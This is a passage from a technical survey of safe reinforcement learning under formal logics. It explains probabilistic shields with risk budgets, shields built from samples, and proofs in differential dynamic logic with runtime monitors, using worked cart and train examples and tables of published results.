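| Grid with two goals | 0.80 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Frozen lake | 0.65 | 0.339 | 0.443 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Continuous grid | 0.80 | 0.548 | 0.687 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Mars rover | 0.80 | 0.681 | 0.775 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The safe rates, measured during exploration, rose in all four environments, and the reward fell only for the rover. On the two tasks with discrete states, the method had a higher safe rate than the LTL-based learner of Hasanbeig and colleagues, whose safe rates were 0.387 and 0.401. The paper's abstract reports a 40.3% reduction in violations, but that figure is the average relative increase in the safe rate. The violation rate fell by about 29% on average.

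All four rates are still below the required level. The agent has to find dangers by running into them, and the penalties discourage actions without forbidding them. Ji and Filieri prove that if some reward-maximising policy satisfies the safety rule, learning eventually converges to such a policy. The proof does not cover tasks where the highest reward requires too much risk, which is where a safety rule matters most.

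### Why a cut-off for each action is not enough

A shield blocks dangerous actions instead of penalising them. To build one for P≤p[F stairs], a program first computes β(s), the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching the stairs from state s. It is 1 on the stairs and elsewhere satisfies

β(s) = min_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′)

The sum on the right is the risk of taking action a and behaving as safely as possible afterwards. If the permitted risk is 0, the shield blocks every action whose risk is above 0. This shield prevents every accident and never interferes with a policy that is already safe.

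With a limit such as 0.2, blocking every action that adds risk would be too strict. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows with a small example that capping how much each action can raise the lowest achievable risk, by a fixed amount or factor, does not control the total risk.

Suppose the cart passes two ramps and then a wet corridor. At each ramp it can drive slowly without risk or quickly with a 0.1 chance of falling down the stairs. In the corridor the risk is 0.1 whatever it does. Driving quickly at one ramp gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, which is within the limit, but driving quickly at both gives 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, which exceeds it. At either ramp, the lowest achievable risk from there on is 0.1 if the cart drives slowly and 0.19 if it drives quickly. A cut-off that depends only on these numbers therefore has to allow the fast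 option at both ramps or at neither.

Long runs make this worse. If a shield allows a fresh 0.01 risk at each of 100 steps, the total risk can reach 63%.

### Carrying a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by adding a number q to the state, which is the risk that the agent may still take. At the start, q equals the limit p. At each step, the agent chooses a probability x(a) for each action and a new budget q(s′) for each possible next state. The shield imposes two conditions:

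Σ_a x(a) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q

q(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

The average of the new budgets may not exceed the old one, and no state may receive a budget that is impossible to keep.

Suppose the cart drives quickly at the first ramp with a budget of 0.2. The budget at the stairs must be 1, because β is 1 there. The budget q′ for continuing must therefore satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9q′ ≤ 0.2, so it is at most about 0.111. Driving quickly at the second ramp would require a budget of 0.19, so the cart must drive slowly there or choose the fast option with a probability of at most about 0.12. If it drives slowly at the first ramp instead, it still has the whole 0.2 and can drive quickly at the second.

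This works because the budget is 1 on the stairs, is never negative elsewhere, and never rises in expectation. If a run ends as soon as it reaches the stairs, the probability of having fallen by step n is therefore at most the expected budget at step n, which is at most p. The argument holds for every policy the shield allows, including a half-trained one, so the limit applies throughout training.

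The agent can also move its budget between possible futures. Suppose a shelf is full half the time, and a risky shortcut is worthwhile only then. With a limit of 0.05, the agent can assign a budget of 0.1 to the case where the shelf is full and 0 to the other. Because of this freedom, if β is exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that keep the risk at or below p. If β is approximate, the reward approaches this optimum as the error shrinks, provided some policy has a risk strictly below p.

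The approximation must be at least β, because a value that is too low would let the agent accept a budget it cannot keep. Ordinary value iteration approaches β from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which approaches β from both sides, and take the upper value.

The experiments used PPO, a standard neural-network learning algorithm, to train agents on six tasks with risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05. In the media-streaming task, an agent keeps a data buffer filled but may use the fast download option in at most half of the 40 steps. Other tasks involve grids with bombs or a lava-lined bridge, and the largest is a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training on all six tasks. On the bomb and bridge grids, it also earned close to the maximum reward of 1. Agents trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian,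 two established methods for constrained learning, learned to respect the limits but failed to optimise the reward on any task.

Shielded training was slightly slower than unshielded training, but much slower on the bridge, where the direct path is too dangerous and the agent has to find a detour. The method also needs the exact transition probabilities for everything that affects safety. In Pacman, it needs them for the movements of the player and the ghost but not for the positions of the coins.

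### What a shield can know about the policy

Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a barrier sends the cart to a north or a south yard with equal probability, each yard has a ramp that always ends on the stairs, and the limit on the probability of a fall is 0.5. A policy that takes the ramp in only one of the yards is safe, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fall. When the cart heads for the ramp in the north yard, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the south yard. If the shield allows the ramp in both yards, it allows the unsafe policy, and if it blocks the ramp in either yard, it interferes with a safe one.

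The risk-budget shield loses no reward, but this does not contradict the theorem. The theorem applies to shields that see only the past and the proposed choice, so that they can be attached to any existing agent. The risk-budget shield requires its agent to commit to a budget for each yard before the barrier. The agent can assign 1 to the north yard and 0 to the south, or the reverse, but not 1 to both.

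For such agents, Heck and colleagues study two simple shields. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have behaved as safely as possible on all other branches. It never blocks a safe policy, but it allows the ramp in both yards. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those branches. It keeps every policy within the limit, but it blocks both ramps, and in the experiments it was as restrictive as a shield with a permitted risk of 0.

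They also describe a middle way that builds a shield from a log of the agent's past choices. The shield first allows only the safest actions. The program then goes through the log and adds each choice if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. In the example, it allows the ramp in whichever yard appears first in the log and blocks it in the other. As the log grows, the shield approaches a point where nothing more can be added safely.

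A program can extend the log while the agent is running, but only between episodes. If it updated the shield during an episode, it would accept the northern ramp in episodes that go north and the southern ramp in episodes that go south, and the total risk would again be 1.

The next table gives results for two drone-delivery tasks with a limit of 0.2 and an agent that ignores safety.

| Shield | Risk, 1,859 states | Choices allowed | Risk, 87,000 states | Choices allowed |
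|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | all | 0.912 | all |
| Permitted risk of 0 | 0 | 21% | 0 | 16% |
| Fixed cut-off | 0.240 | all | 0.139 | 92% |
| Built while running | 0.160 | 54% | 0.197 | 73% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 66% | 0.200 | 74% |

On the larger task, the fixed cut-off did better than the shields with a guarantee, because it was safe and blocked fewer choices. On the smaller task, it blocked nothing and exceeded the limit. In a power-management task, it let a similar agent run with a risk of 0.479 when the limit was 0.01. A designer can't know which outcome to expect without calculating the particular agent's risk.

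In most cases, a shield built from a log came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps. Shields that used only the current state were often much more restrictive. All these shields need a fully known MDP.

### Shields built from samples

If the transition probabilities are unknown, they can be estimated from samples. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) show that a risk-budget shield that treats these estimates as exact often fails. They replace each estimate with a range and require the budget condition to hold for the least favourable probabilities in the ranges. For example, if the cart falls in 5 of 100 tries, a 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 0.016 to 0.113. In practice each range has to be wider than in this example, because the confidence level must hold for all the transitions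 together.

If the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield allows stays within the probability limit in the real environment. The lost reward shrinks as the ranges narrow and β becomes more accurate. Suppose the probabilities are known exactly, total returns lie between −1 and 1, β is off by at most 0.001, and the limit is 0.04 above the computed minimum risk. The loss is then at most 2 × 0.001/0.041, or about 0.05.

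As in model-based learning for LTL, the designer must also know which transitions are possible, or a lower bound on their probabilities. With a bound of 0.01, an action that has always led to the same square needs 368 tries before the 95% interval rules out any other transition.

This shield can handle more than a rule to avoid a single bad state. It accepts any LTL formula whose violations show up after finitely many steps, and combines the environment with an automaton that detects them. This includes the crossing rule but not the shelf rule. The shield still has only one probability limit, which applies to the whole run.

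The experiments used two variants each of media streaming, a bomb grid and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state and an overall confidence of 95%. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the program could build them. With few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no policy was provably safe, so the program could not build a shield. Shields based on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. The measured safety rates are rough because each evaluation used 15 episodes, so one failure changes the rate by almost 7 percentage points.

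The samples came from a simulator that can start in any state and try any action. A real cart can't collect such data without taking the risks the shield is meant to prevent.

Separate ranges for each transition can also be too pessimistic. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a drone in wind that may push it left or right into an obstacle but is unlikely to do both. They instead sample whole environments, each with its own wind, and look for one policy that maximises the lowest satisfaction probability across the sample. A statistical bound then limits the chance that the policy falls below this lowest probability in a newly drawn environment. The guarantee covers most environments, not all, and holds only if new environments come from the same distribution as the sample.

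### A shield without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) needs neither a model nor a simulator. A neural network, the backup critic, learns to estimate the lowest achievable future cost of each action in each state. The agent proposes actions and a budget for each. If the expected budget exceeds what remains, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the average back within the remaining budget.

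This method limits the expected discounted cost, so strictly speaking it does not enforce a PCTL formula, and it has the same weaknesses as the cost budgets described earlier.

The safety guarantee depends on the critic's largest error Δ over all states and actions. The expected cost can exceed the initial budget by at most

2Δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.1, the excess can reach 20, while the cost limits in the experiments were 5 and 10. In a continuous environment, nobody can measure the largest error directly. The theorem therefore shows that a better critic makes the agent safer, but it does not certify any particular trained agent. The proof that the shield preserves the best achievable reward covers only deterministic environments.

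The method did better in practice than the bound suggests. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it on six simulated robot tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with three random seeds each. On two running tasks with a speed limit, the cost stayed below the threshold throughout training, and on two tasks where a robot circles inside a boundary, it stayed below the threshold after a few steps. On two harder tasks, where a robot has to reach a goal among hazards, the average cost stayed below the threshold, but the variation between runs extended above it, and the agent earned less reward than less cautious methods. The only consistently safe alternative on these two tasks, PPO-Saute, earned almost no reward.

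## Differential dynamic logic: learning inside a proved controller

The shields described so far either need a finite list of states with known or estimated transition probabilities, or depend on a learned critic. Neither kind suits the rule that the cart must never be closer to a person than its braking distance, because that rule concerns continuous motion and has to hold from the first day of training. With differential dynamic logic (dL), an engineer instead writes a controller that permits as many actions as possible and proves, before training, that no sequence of permitted actions can cause an accident. A learning agent then chooses freely among those actions.

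Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, argue that proof and learning make up for each other's weaknesses. A proof shows that a set of actions is safe, but usually not which of them is fastest or most comfortable. Reinforcement learning can find the best action, but doesn't guarantee that the actions it tries while learning are safe. Because the proof covers every way of choosing among the permitted actions, it applies to both untrained and trained agents, and the learning algorithm doesn't need to be analysed.

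### Programs that mix decisions with motion

Every safety claim in dL is about a program. These *hybrid programs* contain ordinary instructions as well as differential equations, which describe continuous change.

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | Sets x to the value of e |
| x := * | Sets x to an arbitrary real number |
| ?Q | Continues if Q is true, and otherwise discards the run |
| {x′ = f(x) & Q} | Lets x change along the equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
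| α ; β | Runs α and then β |
| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β |
| α* | Runs α any number of times, including zero |

Here x′ is the rate at which x changes, not a next state as in the formulas for MDPs. Several of these constructs leave something open, such as which branch runs or how long the motion lasts, so *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) defines a program's meaning as a set of pairs of states. A state gives each variable a real number, and a pair (s, t) belongs to the set if the program can start in s and stop in t. The program a := −2 ∪ a := 1 pairs each starting state with two possible end states, and the definition assigns no probability to either.

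Two operators turn programs into claims:

- [α]P ("box") is true in a state if P is true in every state where α can stop.
- ⟨α⟩P ("diamond") is true if P is true in at least one of those states.

A formula can combine them with "and", "not", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" over real numbers. The usual safety claim has the form

init → [(control ; plant)*] safe

where "plant" is the engineers' word for the physical system. It means that if *init* is true at the start, *safe* is true however often the controller decides and the plant responds. A proof shows that the formula is true for all values of its variables. If the braking rate is a symbol rather than a number, one proof covers every braking rate.

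A car that never moves would satisfy such a claim. Platzer uses the diamond to rule this out, with a formula for a car that must stop at a traffic light. For every point p there is a position for the light such that the car *can* pass p:

∀p ∃m ⟨car⟩ x ≥ p

Strictly speaking, dL is a dynamic logic, not a temporal one. The LTL formula G safe requires safety throughout a run, while [α] safe requires it only in the states where α may stop. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, compares the box to the "always" of temporal logic, except that the box names a particular program. In (control ; plant)*, the motion may stop at any moment and the loop after any round. Every moment of a run is therefore a possible stopping point, and the two formulas nearly coincide. They differ for other programs; for example, [x := 1 ; x := 0] x = 0 is valid, although x is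 1 in between. dL also has no built-in clock, so a program that needs one includes a variable t with t′ = 1. Extensions of dL add temporal operators and random events.

### A proof about a train

The introductory example in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a train that has to stop before a point e, the end of the track it has permission to use. The train is at position x with speed v. It can brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A, and its controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds.

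| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| init | A, B and T are positive, and x + v²/(2B) ≤ e |
| control | a := −B ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e) ; a := A) |
| plant | t := 0 ; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0} |
| safe | x ≤ e |

Suppose the train's speed is 10 m/s, B is 2 m/s², A is 1 m/s² and T is one second. If the train brakes immediately, it stops in 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 m. If it accelerates for one second first, it covers 10.5 m, reaches 11 m/s and then needs another 30.25 m to stop. The controller always permits braking, but its test permits acceleration only if at least 10.5 + 30.25 = 40.75 m remain.

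The condition x ≤ e is too weak to carry the proof. It is still true when the train is 20 m from the end at 10 m/s and can no longer stop. The proof needs a *loop invariant*, a stronger condition that is true at the start and stays true after every round. Here the invariant is that the train can still stop in time:

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e

The proof has three steps. First, the initial condition implies the invariant because *init* contains it. Second, one round of control and plant must preserve the invariant. Third, the invariant implies x ≤ e because v²/(2B) is never negative.

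Most of the proof is in the second step, which a proof rule for ∪ splits into one case for each action. While the train brakes, its position increases by exactly as much as its stopping distance shrinks. After one second it has covered 9 m and slowed to 8 m/s, from which it needs 16 m to stop, and 9 + 16 is again 25. While the train accelerates, x + v²/(2B) grows, so it is largest at the end of the cycle, and the controller has already compared that value with e.

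The braking case doesn't require solving the differential equation. The rate of change of x + v²/(2B) is v + v·v′/B, which equals v − v = 0 when v′ = −B, so the sum stays constant. Platzer calls this kind of argument a differential invariant. It is useful for systems whose equations have no simple solution.

For a car that must stop at a light at position m, Platzer also proves that the corresponding inequality is exact:

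v² ≤ 2b(m − x) ↔ [x′ = v, v′ = −b] x ≤ m

The right side is a claim about every future moment of braking. The left side is arithmetic on the current speed and position, so an onboard computer can check it instantly.

Engineers carry out such proofs in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL. Its core, which checks whether each proof step is valid, has fewer than 2,000 lines of code. Errors in the much larger automation around it can make a proof fail but can't make the core accept a false one. However, the proof rules reduce a claim to statements about real numbers, which KeYmaera X usually passes to Mathematica or Z3, outside programs whose answers the user has to trust. An algorithm can decide all such statements in principle, but the worst-case running time is doubly exponential.

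No algorithm can settle every safety question about hybrid programs, so a person often has to supply the invariant. Platzer sees this human input as an advantage for complex systems, since the designer usually knows why the design should be safe. Researchers have used KeYmaera X to verify railway controllers, obstacle avoidance for ground robots, and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

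### From the proof to a monitor

The proof is about a controller that leaves choices open, and an agent has to make those choices while the train is moving. A tool in KeYmaera X called ModelPlex converts the proved model into tests that a computer can evaluate during operation, each with a proof that it is correct. The *controller monitor* tests a proposed action. For the train it amounts to

x⁺ = x ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ (a⁺ = −B ∨ (a⁺ = A ∧ x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e))

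where ⁺ marks the values after the decision. If the agent proposes to accelerate with 40 m left, the monitor returns false and the shield brakes instead.

Such a test also keeps the warehouse cart from braking too late for a person, because the test includes the distance the cart covers before its next decision.

The *model monitor* tests whether the physical system moved as the equations predict. For a braking phase of t seconds it checks

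v⁺ = v − Bt ∧ x⁺ = x + vt − Bt²/2 ∧ 0 ≤ t ≤ T ∧ v⁺ ≥ 0

After one second of braking from 10 m/s, the train should be 9 m further on at 8 m/s. If its speed is 8.5 m/s, the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, and the proof no longer applies to this train. Platzer illustrates this with a model of a bouncing ball that loses no energy when it hits the ground. The model's safety proof is correct, but any real ball violates the monitor because it bounces lower each time.

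Exact equations like these would also fail whenever a sensor is slightly off. ModelPlex has a more general version for systems the controller can only partly observe. Ordinary processors leave another gap because they don't calculate with exact real numbers. The VeriPhy tool closes it by compiling the monitors into machine code, with a proof for each stage of the translation.

### Possible transitions without probabilities

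In the methods for LTL and PCTL, "known transitions" means that the designer knows the probability of each next state. In dL, it means only that the designer knows which next states are possible. For a train that starts to brake at 10 m/s, the model contains every combination of position and speed that the train can reach within the next second, but no probabilities for them.

Feng and colleagues define a model as fitting an MDP if, for every action the controller permits, the plant allows every next state that has positive probability. Two environments with the same possible transitions can therefore use the same shield, even if their probabilities are very different. The agent still has to learn which actions earn the most reward, which depends on the probabilities.

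So the designer needs less information than for the risk-budget shields in the PCTL work, but can't accept a small risk. Suppose the brakes fail completely with probability 0.001 at each step. If the plant includes this failure, no controller for the moving train is provably safe, and if the plant leaves it out, the proof doesn't cover the failure.

### How a faulty controller can pass the proof

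A valid proof can also mislead when the model leaves out runs in which the controller fails. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a controller for a self-driving car that must stop before stationary obstacles. The faulty controller checks only whether the car could reach the obstacle within the next cycle and does not account for the distance needed to brake afterwards.

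Suppose the car stands 1 m before an obstacle, can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at 3 m/s², and decides once per second. At full acceleration it would cover exactly 1 m in the next second, so the controller permits any acceleration. If the car accelerates at 1.8 m/s², after one second it is 0.1 m from the obstacle, moving at 1.8 m/s, and needs 0.54 m to stop.

KeYmaera X nevertheless accepts a proof that this controller is safe. The model gives the obstacle a new position in every cycle and discards runs in which the obstacle is too close for the car to stop. This rules out obstacles that appear directly in front of a moving car, which no controller could avoid, but it also rules out the run in which the controller makes its mistake and the obstacle stays where it is. The proof therefore covers the mistake only in runs where the obstacle then moves out of the way.

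Selvaraj and colleagues add a condition to the proof. In every state that satisfies the invariant, the model must still allow the obstacle to stay where it is. The proof then fails for the faulty controller. The corrected controller adds the braking distance to its test, which gives the test the same form as the one for the train. Without that term, the train in the example could accelerate with 10.5 m left instead of 40.75 m.

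A second kind of error is to make assumptions so strong that the controller never has anything to do. For example, the model may assume that the car's other software never requests a dangerous acceleration. An engineer can detect this by deleting the controller from the model and repeating the proof. If the proof still succeeds, it gives no evidence about the controller.

Monitors would not prevent the accident in the first example. A model monitor would report the stationary obstacle as a violation, but by then the car could no longer stop.

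### Justified Speculative Control

Fulton and Platzer's 2018 method, Justified Speculative Control, puts both monitors around an ordinary learning algorithm. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The model monitor compares the previous state, the previous action and the present state with the model.
2. If they fit, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor permits. If they don't fit, it may choose any action at all.
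3. The environment responds, and the learning algorithm updates its estimates as usual.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the safety formula is valid and the environment always behaves as the plant allows, every state the agent visits during training is safe. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm. With a proved fallback action, it also extends to the policy the agent uses after training. It assumes that the agent observes the whole state exactly, so it does not cover learning directly from camera images.

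The second option in step 2 is the "speculative" part. Once the model turns out to be wrong, the actions it permits are no longer known to be safe, and restoring safety may require an action it forbids. The theorem gives no guarantee in this case. For the train with weak brakes, the algorithm would even allow acceleration, although braking is still the obvious choice.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control, in which a car must follow another without hitting it. The model describes only the gap between the cars and the rate at which it changes. The controller may always widen the gap, but may close it only if enough room remains to switch back to widening it before the cars collide. After training, they ran the learned policy once from each of 12,848 starting states, not counting those in which a crash was unavoidable. A run could end in a crash, in the car falling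 so far behind that it lost the leader, or in steady following.

| Training steps | Learner | Crash | Falls behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | With monitors | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | With monitors | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

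As the theorem predicts, the learner with monitors never crashed, in training or afterwards. Fulton and Platzer write that it also fell behind less often, but their table shows the opposite. After 1,000 steps, it fell behind from 12,559 starting states, compared with 2,162 for ordinary Q-learning. With monitors, the car mostly fell behind the leader where it would otherwise have crashed. Even after 100,000 steps, it followed steadily from only 3.7% of the starting states, compared with 0.6% for ordinary Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning had barely learned the task, so it is a weak comparison for the claim that monitors speed up learning.

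In a second experiment, the simulator was changed to violate the model by moving the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5% at each step. After 100,000 training steps, the policy learned with monitors crashed from 5 starting states, while the ordinary policy crashed from 10,561. So a proof about a slightly wrong model can still prevent most accidents, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

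To improve the agent's behavior after the model fails, Fulton and Platzer also had the agent try to return to states that the model describes, using its distance from them as the objective. The number of crashing states fell from 3 to 2 with disturbances of 5%, from 18 to 16 at 25%, and from 41 to 34 at 50%. Differences this small could be due to chance.

### Keeping several candidate models

Justified Speculative Control relies on a single model and loses its guarantee when that model is wrong. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several models, each with its own proved controller and monitors. The agent may take an action only if every remaining model permits it. After each step, the algorithm discards the models whose monitors the observed transition violates.

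Suppose the engineers don't know whether the rails are dry, with a braking rate of 2 m/s², or wet, with a rate of 1.5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the dry model permits acceleration with at least 40.75 m left, while the wet model requires about 50.8 m. The train must obey the wet model at first. If it brakes for one second and slows to 8 m/s, that rules out the wet model, which predicts 8.5 m/s. From then on, 40.75 m is enough for the train to accelerate at 10 m/s.

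The safety theorem assumes that one of the initial candidates is accurate. The algorithm never discards that candidate, because every observation fits it, and the agent never takes an action that is unsafe under it. The agent is therefore safe even before it knows which model is right. The theorem also requires that, in every state, at least one action is safe under all remaining models. This can fail if, for example, the car must swerve left under one model and right under another.

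If the true braking rate is 1 m/s², one test refutes both models of the train. The published algorithm then permits every action, because it has no models left to check them against. The guarantee therefore depends on the initial list containing an accurate model.

An active version of the algorithm speeds up the process by sometimes choosing actions to tell the models apart. If every state has, for each wrong model, an action that is safe under all models and would refute that model, then the probability that any wrong model remains tends to 0.

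Fulton and Platzer produced the candidates with a library of transformations that change a model and its proof together. One replaces a symbol such as B with a measured value in the formula and in the script that generates the proof. Another adds a disturbance to the equations, tightens the controller's tests to match and repairs the proof. A third lets a stationary obstacle move in a circle. The most ambitious needs no initial model and derives linear differential equations from recorded data, together with a controller and a safety proof.

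The main experiment again used cruise control, but the brakes and engine were stronger or weaker than expected by an unknown factor that changed only between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, while Justified Speculative Control had 204. The new method also earned a higher total reward. In another test, a car had to pass an intersection with another vehicle and then a crossing with a pedestrian. The algorithm restored the full list of models at the start of each part because what it had learned about the vehicle didn't apply to the pedestrian. Both simulations used simplified, discrete versions of the models, and the researchers translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proofs don't cover the code that ran.

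### Bounds that tighten as evidence arrives

A finite list of models can cover wet and dry rails, but it can't cover every braking rate in a continuous range. Measurements are also noisy, and a noisy measurement could rule out the correct model unless the model allows for the noise. Feng and colleagues handle both problems by using symbols in the proof for the bounds on unknown quantities. The engineer proves the controller safe for all values of these bounds, and the shield substitutes better values for the bounds as evidence arrives.

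In one version of the train, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If θ is at least θ_min and φ is at most φ_max, full braking slows the train at a rate of at least

θ_min · B − φ_max

With B = 2, θ_min = 0.8 and φ_max = 0.1, the shield uses a braking deceleration of 1.5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 33.3 m from 10 m/s. If measurements raise θ_min to 0.95 and lower φ_max to 0.05, the stopping distance falls to 27.0 m. One proof obligation is that tightening a bound never makes a state that counted as safe unsafe.

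The unknown can also be a whole function, such as the slope of the track. Suppose a downhill slope adds an acceleration f(x) at position x, and the engineers know only that f never exceeds 0.5 m/s² and changes by at most k = 0.001 m/s² per metre. With the general limit alone, the guaranteed braking rate is again 1.5 m/s² and the stopping distance is 33.3 m. If measurements show that f is at most 0.1 m/s² at the train's current position, it can rise to at most 0.133 m/s² within 33.3 m. The guaranteed braking rate is then 1.867 m/s², and the train stops within 26.8 m.

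A measurement with random error can't give a certain bound, only one that is wrong with some small probability ε. Feng and colleagues average n measurements and add a margin:

bound = average of (measurement + k · distance from here) + σ · z / √n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error, and z is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed error exceeds with probability ε. If σ is 0.1 m/s² and ε is one in a million, z is about 4.75, and a single measurement at the train's current position needs a margin of 0.475 m/s². With 25 measurements, the margin falls to 0.095. But a train that measures once a second at 10 m/s took those measurements an average of 120 m back, and the slope may have changed since then, which adds 0.12. The total is 0.215, still much smaller than 0.475. On a track where the slope can change ten times as fast, the distance would add 1.2, and the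 train should use only recent measurements.

The agent can learn this trade-off because a poor choice loosens the bound but leaves it sound. It also decides when to use its *safety budget*, the total probability of error that the designer accepts. Each new statistical bound uses up its ε, while driving itself uses none of the budget. Once the budget is gone, the shield stops making statistical updates but continues to protect the agent. Feng and colleagues prove that a run of any length is safe throughout with probability at least 1 minus the initial budget.

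The theorem requires two restrictions on how the agent handles data. The agent can choose which measurements to combine based on where and when it took them, but not on their values. Otherwise it could keep the most favourable of twenty readings and discard the rest. It also must not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle, because its state by then may already depend on that measurement.

The experiments cover four tasks. In the first, a train repeatedly carries goods over the same hill. In the second, a train meets a new track in each episode. The researchers ran this task once with irregular slopes and accurate sensors and once with regular slopes and noisy sensors. In the third, a robot must find a bridge over a river at night with a lamp that lights only its surroundings. The last is a variant of ACAS X, in which an approaching aircraft may or may not follow the rules for avoiding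 collisions. For each task, the researchers compared an agent without a shield, one whose shield keeps its initial bounds, and one with the adaptive shield. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| New tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
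| New tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| River crossing | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Approaching aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither shielded agent ever crashed. The agent without a shield still crashed after training in every setting except the irregular tracks, and most often with the aircraft, where it averaged 25 crashes in 10,000 test steps. On the single hill, the adaptive shield recovered a little over half of the return lost with the fixed shield, and in the other settings it recovered most or all of it.

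The river task shows why the bounds have to change. A fixed shield can't let the robot cross because it doesn't update its bounds on where the bridge is. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. On the railway, the agent learned to combine measurements in small batches when the track was irregular and in large batches when the sensors were noisy, and did about as well as the best fixed schedule in each case. In the aircraft task, the agent watched for signs that the other pilot was following the rules, and then made a gentler manoeuvre.

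The absence of crashes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulators satisfied the assumptions of the proofs. It confirms that the software behaves as proved, but it does not show whether engineers can find bounds that hold for a real track or aircraft.

Shielding slowed training by at most 15%, since the monitor only evaluates a formula at run time. Most of the effort comes earlier, when an expert writes the model and finds the invariant. The four tasks produced 32 proof obligations. KeYmaera X could prove 27 of them automatically or with a trivial hint, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove the others in under an hour.

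## What each logic can and cannot express

None of the three logics can express all five of the cart's rules exactly. LTL cannot express the charger rule, PCTL can only approximate the braking rule, and dL has neither probabilities nor an operator for "infinitely often". When a logic cannot express a rule exactly, the designer has to add something from outside the logic, such as a hand-written label or an extra variable, and no proof or algorithm checks that addition.

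### The cart's rules as formulas

In the dL column, "cart" stands for the loop of control and plant. The variable m is the three-valued memory for the crossing rule, d is the distance to the nearest person, and the label "close" means that this person is nearer than the braking distance.

| Rule | LTL | PCTL | dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stairs | G ¬stairs | P≥1[G ¬stairs] | init → [cart] ¬stairs |
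| 2. Crossing | (¬enter W signal) ∧ G (enter → X (¬enter W signal)) | P≥1[¬enter W signal] ∧ P≥1[G (enter → P≥1[X P≥1[¬enter W signal]])] | init → [cart] m ≠ broken |
| 3. Shelves | G F A ∧ G F B | P≥1[G P≥1[F A]] ∧ P≥1[G P≥1[F B]] | Approximate: init → [cart] (⟨cart⟩ A ∧ ⟨cart⟩ B) |
| 4. Charger | None | P≥1[G P≥0.95[F≤10 charger]] | None |
| 5. Braking | Approximate: G ¬close | Approximate: P≥1[G ¬close] | init → [cart] d ≥ v²/(2b) |

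The LTL and PCTL formulas only approximate the braking rule. They use the label "close", which ordinary program code has to compute from speed, distance and braking rate, so a programmer who types v/(2b) instead of v²/(2b) changes the rule without changing the formula. The formulas also apply only at the steps of the MDP, so a cart can come too close to a passing person between two steps without violating them.

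PCTL needs a probability operator in front of every temporal operator. In the crossing rule this does no harm, because a run keeps the rule with probability 1 only if it does so from every state the cart can reach. With lower thresholds, the position of the operator changes the meaning. Compare two versions of the rule that a delivery must follow every order:

- P≥0.9[G (order → F delivery)] is an LTL formula with a probability in front. It requires a 0.9 chance that the cart delivers every order it ever receives.
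- P≥1[G (order → P≥0.9[F delivery])] is a PCTL formula. It requires a 0.9 chance for each order.

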